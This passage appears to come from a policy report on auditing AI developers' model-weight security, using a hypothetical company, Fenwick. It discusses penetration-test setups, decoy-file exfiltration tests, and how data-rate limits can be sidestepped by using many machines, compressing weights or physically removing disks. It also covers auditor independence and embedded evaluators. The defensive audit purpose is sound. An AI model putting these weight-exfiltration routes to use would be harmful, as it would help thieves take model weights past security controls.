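Reviewers can confirm that each control works and still miss an attack that combines several small weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues therefore want security audits to include penetration testing, in which testers look for such combinations.

Fenwick's testers from Harrow Security began with an ordinary employee's laptop and never touched Northcloud's machines. A fuller exercise would use several starting points:

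| Where the testers start | What Fenwick can learn |
|---|---|
| An ordinary employee's account | Whether a criminal with a stolen password could reach the weights |
| The account of someone who can decrypt the weights | Whether anything slows a dishonest engineer down, and whether the logs would identify the thief |
| A Northcloud administrator's account | Whether the provider can copy the weights from a running machine |
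| A Northcloud technician's place beside the machine | Whether locks, cameras and seals would expose someone who tampers with the hardware |

Fenwick doesn't expect to stop three of these four attackers, but it should still test its defenses against them. It excluded Northcloud's staff only for lack of evidence, and testing may reveal cheap ways to make theft harder.

Fenwick cannot authorize attacks on Northcloud's computers. Both companies and the testers should therefore sign an agreement that lists the dates, the off-limits systems, and a person who can stop the exercise at any time. Very few other people at either company should know the dates, or the guards will be unusually alert. The testers should target only a dummy file.

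Northcloud may refuse because other customers use the same building. It could instead set aside one server that holds only the dummy file, as long as the usual staff look after it and the reviewers confirm that its setup matches that of the servers running Fenwick-3.

### The decoy file and the limit on outgoing data

Fenwick can test its alarms by creating a one-terabyte decoy file of random numbers and guarding it exactly like the weights. The testers then try to move the file out of the company by several routes. The reviewers record whether a control blocked each attempt, how long the security team took to notice it, and whether the team could tell which account was responsible.

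The limit on outgoing data largely determines how much time the security team has. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a thief would need:

- at 1 gigabit per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours
- at 1 megabit per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

If the security team takes a day to respond to an alarm, a thief using the faster connection will have the whole file long before anyone acts, while a thief using the slower one will have about 1% of it. The testers can run the slower transfer for a week instead of the full 93 days. They would have moved about 76 gigabytes by then, and Fenwick should have said beforehand how much data could leave before an alarm sounded.

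Reviewers also have to find out what the limit applies to. If it is 1 megabit per second for each machine and the thief controls 100 machines, the theft takes 22 hours instead of 93 days. A thief who accepts a slightly worse model can also shrink the file to a quarter of its size first, which cuts the 93 days to 23.

A limit of one megabit per second would be impractical for the servers that answer users, because it allows only about 125,000 characters of plain text per second and a popular chatbot can easily produce more. Fenwick also needs fast connections to send new models to other data centres. The company might truthfully advertise a strict limit that covers its research machines but not these other routes, so the reviewers should measure each route and ask for a list of every exception.

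Even a strict limit on every route does not stop someone who carries out a disk, or a technician at the cloud provider who copies the weights over a separate connection. An administrator who can raise the limit can get around it. The limit also does not stop an intruder who leaves the weights in place and runs the model on Fenwick's own machines.

Fenwick learns more from a decoy test when the alarm misses an attempt, because a single miss reveals a gap. If the alarm catches ten out of ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, since an alarm with that rate would catch ten independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result also applies only to the routes the testers tried.

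### When to repeat the review

The team's findings start to go out of date as soon as Fenwick changes its systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching how often something is checked to how fast it changes. Auditors would examine a company's management and general security once or twice a year, and return after events such as a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the settings that change daily. Auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when one of them no longer held.

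The reviewers should come back if Fenwick hires another cloud provider, opens a data centre, changes how servers load the weights or suffers a break-in. The comparison between decryptions and approvals can run every night without them. If it shows 20 decryptions without approval, Fenwick should tell the reviewers immediately, even if their next visit is months away.

### Could the reviewers leak something?

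By the end, the team knows where the weights are, who can reach them and which defences failed. A spy would want its notes.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts on how to give outsiders secure access to AI models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven kinds of risk when outsiders evaluate a model, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work is over. It recommends giving evaluators only the access that a task requires, for a limited time. Google supported the project and could gain from tighter limits on outsiders, but the paper argues for making deep access safer instead of reducing it.

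Reviewers can test weight security with decoy weights, the settings and the logs. They never need the real weights, so in that respect the review is less risky than a review of the model itself. The logs and findings are still sensitive, so the reviewers should work on monitored company laptops, in Fenwick's offices if necessary. Fenwick can also divide the work so that the person who inspects the data centre doesn't see the results of the attack exercises. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already use similar arrangements when they show confidential records to a possible buyer.

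These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. If any reviewers can decrypt the weights, Fenwick should add them to the number in its statement and withdraw their access when they leave.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

Fenwick could hire the most lenient firm it can find. Paying the same fee for any verdict helps, but the firm may still hope to be hired again next year. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and avoid depending heavily on one client. Guidelines elsewhere often treat dependence as a risk when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Such a threshold would be hard to apply to the few companies that build the most advanced models. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues say that someone other than the audited company must fund the audit.

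The government's own audits of defence contractors give some support for not letting companies choose their reviewers, though RAND could not tell which kind of regime works best. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the reviewers. This would remove the incentive to please a client, but the reviews would also depend on the regulator's competence.

An unpaid reviewer isn't necessarily independent. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment but received free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to do another assessment.

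### Few qualified reviewers, and attackers they cannot imitate

Few people know enough about advanced AI to audit its developers, and many of them own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. The shortage is less severe for weight security, because many firms already test the security of networks and buildings. These firms can work with specialists who understand how AI companies train and run models. The lead auditor needs to see the security firm's findings, or both may miss a weakness.

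A hired team may miss known weaknesses, as the payment-card industry's scanners did. To check for this, Fenwick could have a third party plant ten known weaknesses before an exercise. If the testers find only two, their failure to reach the weights is weak evidence that the weights are secure.

The hardest limit to overcome is that state attackers have far more resources than outside testers. Harrow's six testers worked for eight weeks, a total of 48 person-weeks. RAND's definition of SL4 assumes an operation by 100 specialists working for a year with a state's resources, or about 5,200 person-weeks. A state could put in more than 100 times as much effort as Harrow, and might use flaws that nobody else knows about. Fenwick can therefore conclude that a state could almost certainly succeed if Harrow does, but it learns almost nothing about such an attacker from a failed attempt.

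Testers can narrow the gap by starting with inside access. Fenwick could assume that a state would find some way to obtain an administrator's account, give the testers one, and see whether the remaining defences hold. This would not test the company against tampered chips or unknown flaws, so Fenwick should keep intelligence services on its list of excluded attackers even after a perfect result.

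### Embedded evaluators

A review that lasts a few weeks can miss what happens the rest of the year. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The company's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first partnership on 18 September. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

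On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment and a place to work, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer has a veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

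Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

The point about revocation is the most serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. The personal ties are also a conflict of interest, but METR still disagreed with Anthropic in November about the early warning threshold.

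Accenture has a different conflict, since it helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Brundage and colleagues want auditing kept strictly apart from consulting.

Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. The tasks it listed for Accenture concern models and their safeguards, not the security of the weights. But Anthropic also wants embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, which could include its promises about weights. Evaluators who work there all year could check the register of copies against what is in storage, or run unannounced decoy tests.

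Evaluators with employee-like access would need careful limits on that access. If it includes the right to request access to systems that process model weights, they will count as sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic does not expect to be able to stop.
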